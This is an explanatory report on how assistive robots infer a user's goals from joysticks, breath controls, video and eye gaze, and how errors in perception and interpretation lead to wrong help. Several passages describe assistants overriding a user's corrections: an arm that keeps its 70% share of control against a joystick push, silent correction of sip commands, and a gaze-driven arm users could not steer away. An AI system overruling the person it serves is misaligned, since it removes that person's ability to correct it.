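# When an assistant misreads the person it serves: perception errors as a route to misalignment

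## How an assistant infers what a person wants

A robot arm mounted on a wheelchair can fetch a cup for someone who cannot reach it. Suppose there are two cups on the table, and the person looks at the one on the left. A camera tracks their eyes and sends the direction of their gaze to the arm's software, so the arm can start moving without a spoken command. But the camera sits slightly crooked, and the system registers the person as looking at the right-hand cup. The arm moves smoothly and promptly, and it is programmed only to help, but it brings the wrong cup.

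Engineers use the term "intent inference" for estimating a person's goal from behaviour that a machine can observe. Robot arms, powered prosthetic legs, and driverless cars that must respond to a traffic officer's raised hand all depend on it. The assistant is the machine or program that acts for the overseer, the person whose wishes it should serve and whose corrections it should accept.

Requiring a user to give explicit commands can slow the work down and add to their mental load, according to Jain and Argall's *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*. Leaving the user to do all the steering is not much better. The robot arm in their study moves in six independent ways and the joystick in only three, so an unaided user has to keep switching the joystick from one set of movements to another. An arm that guesses the target can take over some of that work.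 In this arrangement, which engineers call shared autonomy, the machine combines the person's input with help towards an inferred goal.

### Five links from a wish to a response

When an assistant helps a person get a cup, five things happen in order. The person intends something, then acts with a glance, a push on a joystick or a muscle twitch. Sensors record the act, and software interprets the record, in practice by assigning probabilities to possible goals. Then the assistant responds.

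A failure at any of these links can result in the same wrong cup. The person may have glanced to the right because something moved there, the tracker may have been crooked, the software may have treated every glance as a request, or the arm may have moved at full speed on a guess barely better than chance. The repairs for these faults have little in common, so the links are worth treating separately.

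The steps people most easily confuse are sensing and interpretation. A perception error is a difference between what the person did and what the assistant records or recognises them as having done. For example, a camera can capture a raised palm perfectly while the software mislabels it as a wave. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* describes a robot that works out a person's plan by matching observed actions against known plans, which assumes the robot sees everything the person does. If it misses one action, it may fail to recognise the plan, however good its rules about plans are.

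An assistant can also record a person's actions accurately but draw the wrong conclusion from them because its model of human behaviour is wrong. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) had eight students steer a robot towards objects on a table by moving their own arms in front of a body-tracking camera. The software that guessed the target assumed, roughly, that people take short paths to what they want, but some students moved one joint at a time to break the problem up. When the researchers took the recorded movements and varied the position of the non-target object, the software sometimes picked the wrong object. They attributed the deeper problem to an incorrect model of human behaviour.

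### From an act to a probable goal

Most of these systems rest on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write g for a goal and o for what the sensor recorded. Then

P(g | o) = P(o | g) × P(g) / Σ P(o | g′) × P(g′)

where the sum runs over every goal g′ on the assistant's list. P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the reading came in. P(o | g) is the likelihood, meaning how probable that reading would be if g were the goal. The result is the assistant's belief, and it serves as the prior for the next reading.

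The likelihood packs two models into one number. With u standing for the act itself,

P(o | g) = Σ P(o | u) × P(u | g)

and the sum runs over all the acts the person might have performed. P(u | g) is the behaviour model: what would someone with this goal do? P(o | u) is the observation model: how would that act show up in the sensor? Plenty of systems leave the observation model out and treat the reading as the act. Jain and Argall's software takes joystick commands more or less as they arrive, after averaging over two seconds to smooth out jitter.

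For the behaviour model the usual choice is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. People choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(u | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, u, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, u′, g))

Here s is the current situation, Q scores how well an act serves the goal, and β sets how reliable the person is. Aronson and Short (2024) explain in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* that β = 0 describes someone who acts at random and an infinite β describes someone who never errs. If a person can glance at either of two cups, and the wanted cup scores one point higher, they will look at it 80% of the time when β is about 1.39.

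Jain and Argall fitted a single value of β to data from a pilot experiment and left a separate value for each user to future work. Awkward controls, impairments and distractions make people's commands less exact, to varying degrees. If β is set too high, the assistant treats a careless nudge as strong evidence of what the person wants.

Their formula also assumes a 10% chance at each step that the person has switched to another goal. They tested the inference by itself by replaying 30 recorded movements of an arm that an expert had driven by joystick, in scenes with two to four possible targets, and asking people to name the target while the arm was moving. People found this hard and often said they were not sure. Software that combined the arm's distance from each target with the noisy-rationality model was right more of the time than the people were. An older method, which compares the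 path so far with the best path to each target, rarely gave an uncertain answer, so it was both right and wrong more often. When novice drivers switched targets partway, it gave high probabilities to the wrong one.

### Blending, and the price of a wrong guess

A belief about goals does nothing until a rule turns it into motion. Arbitration is the rule that decides how much control goes to the person and how much to the assistant, and the basic version is a weighted average:

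command sent to the robot = (1 − α) × user's command + α × assistant's command

The assistant chooses the command that would best reach the user's most likely goal. This command is then averaged with the user's own, using a weight α that ranges from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the assistant does. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed this average, which they called policy blending, as a common description of many older methods, and developed it in a journal article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses the same average when a person steps in to correct a robot that is still learning, though without a list of goals.

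Usually α rises with confidence. Jain and Argall measure confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest goals. Below a gap of 30 percentage points their arm gives no help; above 90 it takes 70% of the control, which is the ceiling. Other designs use the belief differently. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) returns control to the person when no known goal explains their input, while Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, choose the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals still in play. (They treat the problem as an assistance game, in which person and robot share the person's goal but only the person knows it.)

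Assistance helps when the assistant guesses the person's goal correctly. Jain and Argall's 12 volunteers, all able-bodied and new to robot arms, finished faster and switched control modes less with assistance than with the joystick alone. The researchers also warn that help towards the wrong goal could be worse than no help. Their experiment compared ways of guessing the goal and did not measure the harm from wrong guesses, so evidence for the warning has to come from other sources.

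Dragan and Srinivasa deliberately made their robot guess wrong. The student's target was always the farther of two objects. In some trials the researchers told the robot which object that was. In the others, the software assumed the target was whichever object was nearer, so it guessed wrong until the student's movements came closer to the target. These trials took 30.1 seconds longer than those in which the robot had the right target, and the average task in the study lasted about 28 seconds. The researchers also compared a timid assistant, which never took full control, with an aggressive one, which took over once its confidence passed a threshold. They estimated that the aggressive version was more efficient overall only if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. The study had only eight students and one kind of task, so nobody should apply that number to other machines. It is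 still believable that the more control an assistant takes, the more accurate its guesses have to be.

*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) compares wrong help with no help, rather than with right help. In the study, 18 people tried to grasp an object standing between and behind two others. One version of the assistant had a list containing only the other two objects, so it kept pulling the arm towards them. People did significantly better with the plain joystick, and none of them preferred the assistant. They rated their frustration at 5.28 out of 7 with it and 1.61 without it. "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" one said. They could finish the task only because the designers had capped α at 0.8, which left users enough control to overcome the assistant's pull.

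The researchers built this task to be easy by hand and hard for that assistant, so it shows that wrong help can be worse than none but gives little evidence of how often that happens. The error was in interpretation, not in perception in the sense used here. The joystick recorded every push correctly, but the person's goal was missing from the assistant's list, and no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a goal that isn't on the list.

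### Two cups and a faulty tracker

A small calculation shows how a perception error gets through this inference process. The example and its numbers are made up for this report. Before any glance, the person is equally likely to want cup A or cup B, and they look at the cup they want in 80% of glances. The tracker records three glances at A.

If the tracker is accurate, each reading multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.8/0.2, or 4. After three readings, the odds are 64 to 1, which corresponds to a 98.5% belief in A.

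Now suppose the tracker swaps the cups in 10% of its readings, independently each time, and the designers know it. If the person wants A, the tracker records A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If they want B, it records A with probability 0.26. Each reading of A now multiplies the odds that the person wants A by about 2.85, so three such readings bring the assistant's belief to 95.8%, and a fourth brings it back to 98.5%. When the observation model describes random error correctly, the assistant needs only a little more time to reach the same confidence.

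A calibration fault can also make the tracker report A whatever the person does. The reading then carries no information, because it is the same whether the person wants A or B, and the right belief stays at 50%. But an assistant designed for a working tracker still multiplies its odds by 4 after each reading. It reaches 98.5% confidence in A after three readings, as before, and odds of about a million to one after ten, so repeated readings make it more confident in a constant error. An assistant that allows for the 10% of random swaps also passes 99.9% by the tenth reading. About half the time the person does want A, gets A, and has no reason to suspect the tracker.

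The weak point is an assumption in the derivation. Jain and Argall state it openly: once the goal is given, each observation is independent of the earlier ones. One crooked mounting behind every reading breaks that. (They mention calibration errors as a limit on the quality of gaze data, though their own system did not use gaze.)

A cautious blending rule, which ties the arm's help to its confidence, doesn't protect the person when that confidence is mistaken. Under Jain and Argall's thresholds, the correct 50–50 belief about the two cups has a gap of zero, so the arm gives no help. The mistaken belief has a gap of almost 97 points, so the arm takes 70% of the control, the most it can take.

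Aronson and Short approach a related problem through control theory, the study of how systems respond over time to their inputs. They show that the Bayesian update behaves like a running total, which a constant input pushes up without limit. They worry that a user who changes goals must then put in as much effort as they spent on the old goal before the system registers the new one. They suggest shrinking the total by a fixed factor at each step, but leave this idea for later user studies. With the stuck tracker and a factor of one half, belief in A would level off at 94.1%, which is less extreme but still far from 50%.

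An observation model that allows for the fault does help. If the assistant starts with a 1% prior probability that its tracker is stuck on A, its belief that the person wants A is 96.6% after three readings of A, but falls to 92.1% after ten and 52.9% after thirty. Someone who wanted A would still look at B about one time in five, so a working tracker would almost certainly have recorded B by the thirtieth reading. The long run of identical readings is therefore evidence that the tracker is stuck. Readings from a stuck tracker don't show which cup the person wants, so the assistant needs another source, such as the joystick or a question.

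### Is an honest misreading "misalignment"?

People who work on AI safety would disagree about whether the arm with the crooked tracker is misaligned, largely because they mean different things by the word.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for early work on training AI from human feedback, uses the term "alignment" narrowly. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined alignment, or more exactly "intent alignment", as an AI trying to do what its user wants. The stock example of failure is a system that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. By this definition the arm is aligned, because it was trying to bring the cup the person wanted and was mistaken about which cup that was.

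A good argument for this definition is that recalibrating the tracker fixes the arm, but better information does not fix a system that already has accurate information about what people want and pursues a different goal. A mistaken helper also has a reason to welcome correction, which a system with other aims lacks. The definition fits simple machines a little less well, since it is not obvious that a weighted average of two commands is "trying" to do anything.

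Others define misalignment by what the system does. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* counts any behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent as misaligned, and one of its examples is an AI that acts for its user with unintended bad consequences. *What is AI Alignment?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, likewise requires a system's goals and behaviour to match what people actually want. The arm is misaligned under both definitions. One argument for this usage is that the person overseeing the arm cannot inspect its aims and has to live with what it does. Another is that classing misunderstandings as problems of "competence" may make them look less urgent than they are.

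The broad usage of "misaligned" can cover too much, though. OpenAI's safety document for Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, describes a model as misaligned when it "makes a harmful mistake". Dentosal, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, questioned that wording. If every harmful mistake qualifies, the word no longer distinguishes errors of perception from wrong goals.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, with "knowingly" extended to any cause that lies in the system or its training and that the system could in principle predict. Harm that depends on outside facts nobody gave the system is a mistake. The document's example is an AI that tells a joke about death to a user who, unknown to the AI,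 is at a funeral. By this test, a tracker knocked crooked this morning looks like a mistake, while a behaviour model that training got wrong could count as misalignment if it leads to harm. The stuck tracker is harder to classify after thirty identical readings, because the assistant's own data then contains evidence of the fault.

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that misalignment should be judged against a target fixed beforehand and by what was knowable at the time, a condition that either camp could accept. A bad outcome alone cannot prove misalignment, because almost any harm can be called "unintended" after the fact. Experiments with robot arms often meet the first requirement easily, since the researcher tells the participant which object to reach before the arm moves. Outside the laboratory, the only evidence of the person's intention may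 be the behaviour that the assistant misread.

The choice of word matters most when the person objects. Suppose the arm infers goals from gaze alone, the tracker is stuck on A, and the person pushes the joystick hard towards B. The arm has 70% of the control, so it still moves towards A. By Christiano's definition, it is an aligned assistant making an error. But it is still overruling the person, and being aligned in this sense does not make it any easier to stop.

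## Joystick commands the user did not mean

The person pushing the joystick towards cup B knew which cup they wanted and pushed the right way, but users sometimes give commands they don't mean. A tremor can turn a push to the left into a push forward, and someone who has forgotten which setting the joystick is in may lower the arm when they meant to turn it. In both cases the sensor records the push correctly, and the error occurs earlier, between what the user intends and what they do.

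### A straw with four commands

*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) describes an assistant that distinguishes the command a user intended from the command the interface measured. The study used a sip-and-puff device instead of a joystick. The device is a straw that registers hard and soft sips and puffs, and it is often the only one that people with severe motor impairments can operate.

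With so few commands, the user has to switch between modes that each control one dimension of movement, as with Jain and Argall's joystick. The robot in the study was a simulated point that could move along two axes and rotate, so it had three modes. Two of the breaths moved it one way or the other within the current mode, and the other two cycled through the modes clockwise or counter-clockwise. Because breath controls both movement and mode, a puff of the wrong strength can switch the mode when the user wanted to move the robot. Fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw make these errors more likely.

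Joysticks can also be hard to use when they offer few commands. In a pilot study, researchers compared a joystick, a head array, which the user works with head movements, and a sip-and-puff, which the user works by sipping and puffing on a straw. When they limited the joystick and head array to the sip-and-puff's few commands, people did worse with them, and the differences between the three devices largely disappeared. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from having to control many movements with few commands, whichever part of the body the user gives them with.

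The assistant estimates which action the user wanted from the breath it measured:

P(a | m) ∝ P(a) × Σ P(m | i) × P(i | a)

Here a is the wanted action, such as "switch mode clockwise", i is the breath the user intended, and m is the breath the straw measured. The sum runs over the four possible breaths. This is the same Bayesian reasoning that other assistants apply to goals, but used to infer the user's next action.

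P(a) describes what someone with the user's goals and beliefs would do next. P(i | a) accounts for memory errors, since a user may forget which breath triggers which action, and P(m | i) accounts for mistakes in producing the breath. The researchers measured both kinds of error separately for each participant. They tested memory by showing a picture of an action and having the person choose the matching breath, then tested production by naming a breath and having the person produce it. Participants had five seconds for each answer.

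The software decides whether to intervene by finding the most probable action and looking up the breath that should produce it. If the measured breath matches, the command goes through. If it doesn't, the software intervenes only when the entropy of its belief is below a set threshold, meaning that the probability is concentrated on a few actions. The filtering version then drops the command, so nothing moves, while the corrective version sends the command it infers the user meant.

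Ten people steered the point along set paths, in 120 trials without help, 120 with filtering and 120 with correction. A trial succeeded if the point reached the right position and angle within 50 seconds. Correction gave the shortest times and significantly more successes. Participants reported a lower workload with correction and strongly preferred it. In successful trials, both kinds of help kept mode switches to the minimum of five, while people without help used up to three times as many.

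Filtering, however, was slower than no help at all. The abstract credits the assistance in general with shorter times, but the results support that only for correction. In the published version, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2021) offer a likely reason. With three modes, two switches in the wrong direction lead to the same mode as one in the right direction. Someone without help who kept making the same mistake could end up in the right mode anyway, whereas the filter blocked the mistake every time and left them where they were. (People still rated the filter easier to use than no help.)

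Neither version reports whether any of the ten participants had a motor impairment. This is a serious gap because the method is meant for people with motor impairments, whose slips may be more frequent or follow other patterns. *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall, 2024) later tested a related system on a robot arm with people who had spinal cord injuries. The system improved safety and reduced their mental load, though the paper presents the work as feasibility case studies.

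### Wrong ideas about the machine

A user can also issue the command they meant and be surprised by the result. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied people who misunderstood a machine's dynamics, the rules by which it responds to commands. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and played as though gravity were weaker than it was.

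The researchers recorded people trying to land at nine sites. Because they knew each player's target, they could search for the physics under which the player's moves would have made sense. They compared 100 random settings of the game, and the moves were best explained by people playing as if the game were slower than it really was. The assistant then used this slower physics to predict where the player expected each command to send the lander, and carried out the command that would have the most similar effect in the real game.

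With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. When asked whether the game carried out their actions, they rated it 4.83 out of 7 without help and 5.50 with it, a difference that could be chance. When asked whether it carried out their *intended* actions, they rated it 2.75 without help and 5.25 with it. The ratings show that the game had registered players' commands correctly even without help, but those commands did not match what the players intended.

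This doesn't prove that players believed the slower physics was real. Assistance also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which might make the game easier for anyone. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

Their method has to be given the user's goal while it learns the user's mistaken beliefs. In a simulated test, learning the goal and the beliefs together worked much worse. Gopinath and colleagues' calibration similarly relied on known intentions, because the researchers told people which breath to produce. If the person's intention is never known, odd behaviour could come from a mistake or an unusual goal, and the behaviour alone may not show which.

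### Goals the robot never considered

Sometimes both the command and the user's understanding are sound, but the user's goal is missing from the robot's list of possible goals. Belsare and colleagues' participants had to work against an arm whose list included only two of the three objects on the table. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list with one that changes during the task. It uses a particle filter, a statistical method that keeps a set of weighted guesses and repeatedly updates both the guesses and their weights.

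A large language model guesses the user's goals. It receives a written description of the scene and the goals the user has already completed or rejected, and proposes new ones such as "open the oven". The software collects proposals until it estimates at least a 95% chance that the next one would repeat an earlier one. It then compares the user's joystick input over the past second with the motion each goal would require, and gives more weight to the goals that fit.

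If every goal on its list would take the arm more than 90 degrees away from the user's push, the software treats this as a sign that it has missed the goal or is helping in the wrong way. It gives no help, and the language model takes the failure into account in its next proposals. But this check is too lenient to catch the error when the user wants an unlisted object next to a listed one, because the push fits the listed object well enough. The software also discards goals that the language model proposed only once, so unusual goals are the most likely to be missing from the list.

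The user's main protection is how little the arm helps. It assists only when one goal has more than 80% of the weight, and even then it takes 10% of the control, whereas Jain and Argall's arm could take 70%. The user alone opens and closes the gripper.

In a study with 12 people, this method matched the plain joystick on success and completion time, and people spent less time steering. Eleven of the 12 liked it best, and the other person preferred the joystick. Printed markers identified the objects for the camera, so the study did not test what happens when the camera mistakes one object for another.

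### Reading intent from video

A joystick push shows which way the user wants the robot to move, but not why. Someone moving a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot probably wants the pot, even if the laptop is closer. In *CASPER*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025) use vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, to make this kind of judgement from camera views of the robot. One model lists plausible tasks, and another uses a series of recent images to pick the most likely one. Their system, Casper, repeats the second model's choice several times in parallel and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. It speaks the suggestion aloud, and the user presses one key to accept or another to refuse. The robot carries out the suggested step by itself only if the user accepts.

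Thirteen able-bodied people completed 88.9% of their tasks with Casper, 76.4% with manual control, and 40.3% and 45.0% with two older methods of guessing the target. Casper's 11% failure rate does not measure how often it misread people's intentions, because participants described cases in which the robot understood them but bungled the action.

Fu and colleagues, who used Casper as a comparison in their own study, got worse results with it. It often inferred the wrong task, and users had to keep overriding it until it found the right one. One complaint was that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal." The two studies are hard to compare, because Fu and colleagues ran Casper on a different AI model and included tasks for which it had no prepared skill. Still, they show that with a confirmation step, a wrong guess interrupts the user but the robot does not act on it.

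*GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that uses images from a camera near a robot's gripper, along with the gripper's own movement, to infer which object the operator wants to grasp. In 20 grasping steps recorded on a real robot arm, the true target was always among the system's candidates. On average, the system settled on the target after 3.7 seconds, almost 50 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it, and from then on its best guess was right 96.4% of the time. In the worst case, where the target was a tea bag among similar tea bags, it picked the right one immediately but then favoured something else for about 13 of the next 41 seconds.

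These numbers come from recordings of a single operator, who held the robot still for ten seconds before each step. GUIDER did not help or request confirmation during the trials. The 3.7 seconds is the time to the first sustained *correct* guess, and a robot deciding when to help could not identify that moment without already having the target.

In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) try to infer from video both the current action, such as picking up an apple, and the "mission" it serves, such as putting the apple on a plate. The same grasp could also be the start of handing the apple to someone. They trained a model on 5,500 recorded robot episodes and tested it on 550 others. The correct mission was among the ten labels closest to the model's answer, out of 539 possible labels, 79% of the time. The correct action was among the ten closest 77% of the time. Some misses were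 only differences in wording, such as "pot lid" for "silver pot lid".

A more worrying problem is that the prediction depends so little on watching the operator. On a scale where 1 means the predicted and true descriptions match, the model's mission score was already 0.78 from the first frame of an action and rose only to 0.85 near the end. Much of its success seems to come from patterns in what people usually do in such a scene, given the steps already completed, and these patterns are a poor guide when the operator wants something unusual.

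Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no calibrated measure of confidence, so it cannot reliably indicate when its predictions should be trusted. It is therefore important that the operator reads and approves the predicted mission before the robot takes over. In five real tasks with five trials each, people spent 35% less time steering with this model than with predictions from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

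### Slip or decision?

An assistant that changes improbable commands could overrule a person who meant them. Gopinath and colleagues reply that their user remains "maximally in control" because the software steps in only when it is confident. Their experiment could not test this claim. The paths were fixed and participants were told to use as few mode switches as possible, so they had no good reason to make any move other than the best one, and the filter blocked every other input.

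They suggest using correction where success is critical, for example when crossing a street in a powered wheelchair. Suppose a soft puff drives the chair forward and a soft sip reverses it. In this invented example, the user wants to reverse once in 1,000 commands during a crossing. The user sips by mistake 2% of the time when meaning to puff, and a deliberate sip registers correctly 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 commands, the straw will then record about 20 mistaken sips and one deliberate one. When it records a sip, the formula gives a probability of about 95% that the user meant to go forward. If that is high enough for the software to intervene, the chair drives on. The software will be right about 20 times out of 21, but a car may be coming the time it is wrong.

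To tell a slip from an intended command, the model needs an accurate slip rate for this user. If the user made this mistake once in 1,000 tries instead of 20 times, the odds that the command was a slip would be about even. A short calibration session can't reliably distinguish those rates.

The model should also account for repetition. With the original numbers, a second sip would raise the probability that the user wants to reverse to 69%, if slips are independent. Gopinath and colleagues' formula treats each breath separately, so repeating a sip doesn't help the user. But repetition doesn't prove intent, because someone who has confused sips with puffs will repeat the mistake.

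Users can insist on a command only if they notice the intervention. A filter is easy to notice because nothing moves, but the 2020 paper describes correction as happening "without the user's awareness". Asking for confirmation would help, but users who answer yes or no through the same straw can make the same slips, whereas Casper's users had a keyboard.

In *Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance*, Loke and Argall trained a neural network to infer the intended breath from patterns in the signal over time, without modelling the user's plan. In a study with people who had spinal cord injuries, this reduced collisions, and participants found it easier and more intuitive than control without it. The method should be less likely to misread a deliberate sip made for an unusual purpose, because it doesn't use the purpose to infer the breath. But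 it can't detect a perfectly executed breath that the user chose because they misremembered the controls.

An assistant that relies on the user's plan needs to know what the user knows. If the user in the street has seen the car, reversing becomes the obvious choice rather than a one-in-a-thousand one. A chair that has not detected the car will keep treating the sip as a mistake.

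## Eye gaze as a sign of intent

Where people look can show what they have noticed, and often what they are about to do. A wheelchair that tracked its user's eyes, for example, might register that they had just looked at an oncoming car. *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (Aronson and Admoni, 2022) cites an experiment in which people made sandwiches by hand and looked at the target during 87% of their reaching movements. Joystick input reveals less about what someone intends, because it shows only the next bit of movement. Someone steering a robot arm towards one of two distant cups pushes forward at first, whichever cup they want.

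But people also look at things they don't want. They watch the robot's hand, check for obstacles and get distracted. Much of what researchers know about gaze and assistive arms comes from Reuben Aronson, Henny Admoni and their colleagues, who first recorded people's eye movements and later let gaze influence where the arm went.

### Where people look while steering an arm

For *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, Aronson, Santini and colleagues (2018) asked 24 able-bodied people to position a robot's fork above one of three bites of food. They used a joystick that controlled two kinds of movement at a time, and wore glasses with one camera pointed at the eye and another at the scene. Each person did five trials at each of four levels of help, which ranged from none to the robot picking a bite at random and fetching it alone.

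The researchers called a glance at the food "planning" if the joystick was at rest and "monitoring" if the person was moving the arm. In 76% of trials, people made a planning glance before first moving the robot, much as they would before reaching by hand. They rarely made another, and only about one in seven of the one-second periods before a joystick movement contained a planning glance. An assistant that misses the first one may therefore wait a long time for the next.

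People made monitoring glances mostly while sliding the fork across the plate. When they rotated it, they tended to watch the robot. One participant spent 12 seconds turning the robot's hand and looked only at the robot, presumably to check that its parts would not collide.

People also move their eyes differently when a robot is doing the work. Software could tell with 83% accuracy whether people were steering or only watching, based on one-second patterns of eye movement. An assistant's model of the user's behaviour may therefore stop being accurate once the robot arm starts to help.

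These results come only from the recordings that were good enough to use. To calibrate an eye tracker, the person looks at several known points, and the software fits a formula that converts pupil position into a point in the scene. If the glasses later slip, the formula stays the same and the readings shift, which is the kind of constant error that caused the arm's mistake with the two cups. The researchers calibrated the tracker once per person and could not adjust its eye camera for different faces. Eyelashes, eyelid shape and make-up also caused problems. After the researchers removed unreliable trials, 36% were left, from 16 people. Removing them is sensible in a study of behaviour, but an assistant in someone's kitchen has to help even when the tracking is unreliable.

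### Guessing the goal from a string of glances

Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni (2021), in *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, tested whether software could identify the target from recordings of this kind. They used 64 successful trials in which people speared one of three marshmallows without help. Participants had said beforehand which marshmallow they would aim for, so the researchers knew the correct target.

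People seldom looked directly at the target. Only 16% of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one thing) in the dataset landed on any marshmallow, and in six of the 64 trials the researchers found no such fixation. People can use peripheral vision or remember where the food is.

The simplest method they tried counts fixations:

P(g) ∝ exp(number of fixations on g)

The method multiplies the odds that a person wants a marshmallow by about 2.7 for each extra look at it. Suppose someone looks three times at the marshmallow they want and five times at one they are trying to steer around. The method then favours the wrong marshmallow by about 7 to 1, because it counts every look at a marshmallow as a sign that the person wants it. It also ignores looks at the robot.

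Their alternative used the order of the glances. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as the output of a few unseen states, each with its own probabilities for where the eyes go and which state comes next. The researchers trained one three-state model per marshmallow and gave longer fixations more weight. For a new trial, the software computes the probability of the whole sequence of glances under each model, then applies Bayes' rule with equal priors. The model for the third marshmallow can therefore capture a pattern in which the person looks mostly at the fork and may glance at the other two marshmallows on the way.

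With three marshmallows, guessing would be right a third of the time. In 64 trials, the sequence model was right 67.1% of the time, counting 57.8%, and the usual method based on joystick commands 53.1%. The sequence model therefore beat counting by about six trials and the joystick method by about nine. When the researchers tested it only on people whose data it had not seen in training, it was right 59.4% of the time, or in 38 trials compared with 37 for counting.

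The sequence model was also much faster. When it started with a wrong guess and changed to the right one, it typically settled within the first 9% of the trial. The joystick method took 45%, though only nine of its trials qualified for the comparison.

The sequence model's mistakes were worse, however. If a person never looked at any of the marshmallows, counting left all three equally likely, while the sequence model still made a prediction and gave the right one a probability near zero. The researchers scored both outcomes as wrong, but if an assistant helps only when it is confident, a tie would leave the arm still, while a confident error would send it to the wrong food.

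Aronson and colleagues also matched each fixation to an object by hand, so their software never had to distinguish whether a slightly misplaced reading belonged to the marshmallow or to the fork hovering over it. They found that the joystick was no more likely to fail in trials where gaze failed than in other trials, which suggested combining the two.

### When gaze moves the arm

Aronson and Admoni tried the combination on a working robot. They began by asking when an earlier guess would be of any use, because the joystick is better than it looks. If people follow the noisy-rationality model, in which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, they tend to reveal their goal just when the assistant needs it. With two possible goals and high enough stakes, the expected loss from the assistant's action obeys

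expected loss ≤ R_max / (1 + exp(R_min) / (N − 1))

Here N is the number of available actions, and R_min and R_max are the penalties for the least and most serious mistakes. The exponential term soon dominates. With five actions and a penalty of 10 for every mistake, the bound is below 0.002.

The result doesn't hold when the controls prevent people from showing what they want. With a joystick that moves the arm in only two ways at a time, people have to do one part of the job first. They may push the arm forward for several seconds, as they would for either cup, while an assistant with the correct goal could already be moving it sideways. An early glance at the cup they want ought to help in this case.

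The researchers built their task around this gap. The arm started midway between two cups whose handles pointed in different directions, so its first movements were the same for either cup, and only the sideways movement and final twist depended on the choice. Twelve people did four trials with each of three assistants, which guessed the cup from the joystick, from gaze, or from both. Because of the pandemic, they took part from home, using a joystick and an eye tracker attached to a laptop and watching the robot in the laboratory over video.

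Belief based on the joystick rose smoothly, while belief based on gaze usually stayed at 50% until the person first looked at a cup, then jumped almost to certainty. Of the 47 trials with the combined assistant, 21 produced a gaze prediction within the first 20 seconds, nine produced a later one and 17 produced none. The 21 trials with early predictions were significantly shorter than trials with the joystick-based assistant, and people spent a smaller share of the time pushing the joystick.

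People who glance at their cup early may be quicker or more decisive anyway, and the study could not assign anyone to glance early. But the arm's movements support the study's explanation. When people glanced early, the arm started helping sooner in the sideways direction, where the goals differed, but not in the forward direction, where they did not.

Across all its trials, the combined assistant was no better than the joystick-based one. Aronson and Admoni suspect that the early glances were too few or their benefit too small, and that bad gaze predictions cancelled some of the gain. Another factor may have been how the assistant combined its evidence, which was to multiply the two probabilities for each cup and rescale the results. If the gaze prediction is 99% for the left cup and the joystick prediction is 90% for the right, the combined probability for the left cup is still about 92%.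 After one stray glance, the user would need to push the joystick clearly enough for 99% confidence in the right cup to make the two cups equally likely.

The assistant that used gaze alone did worst, and its trials took significantly longer than those with either of the other assistants. In 33 of 95 trials people never looked directly at a cup, so the arm helped with the opening movements and then stopped helping. A wrong guess did more harm than no guess. If someone glanced at the wrong cup, or the tracker misplaced a glance, the arm moved toward the wrong cup. To steer away without knocking that cup over, the person had to watch it and the robot's hand, and the assistant counted those looks as further evidence that the person wanted the cup.

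People found this nearly impossible to correct. Pushing the joystick all the way towards the other cup did not help, because this assistant ignored the joystick when it guessed the goal. One participant compared the experience to holding "a slimy eel", and some gave up and went for the cup the robot had chosen. Anyone who looked only at which cup the arm picked up would have counted those trials as successes.

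The loop arises because the assistant's model ignores how the assistant's own actions affect where the person looks. While the arm is still, a look at the right-hand cup is good evidence that the person wants it. Once the arm is moving toward that cup, a person who wants the other one has just as much reason to look, so the look should count for little or nothing. A behaviour model would have to predict where a person with each goal would look, given what the arm is doing.

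Eight of the 12 participants also noticed no response to gaze in any condition, and only one correctly identified which assistants used it. That kept their behaviour natural, as the researchers wanted, but people can hardly correct a command they don't know they are giving. Aronson and Admoni suggest using gaze for an early guess and ignoring it as soon as the joystick distinguishes between the goals. The assistant's final choice of goal would then at least depend on the input people control on purpose.

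### The Midas touch

The other option is to tell users that looking at an object is a command. Many people with severe paralysis can still move their eyes, and an arm that fetches whatever they look at would need no joystick. But people also need their eyes to see, and any look could trigger a command they didn't intend. Engineers call this the Midas touch problem, after the king in Greek myth who turned everything he touched to gold, even the food he wanted to eat.

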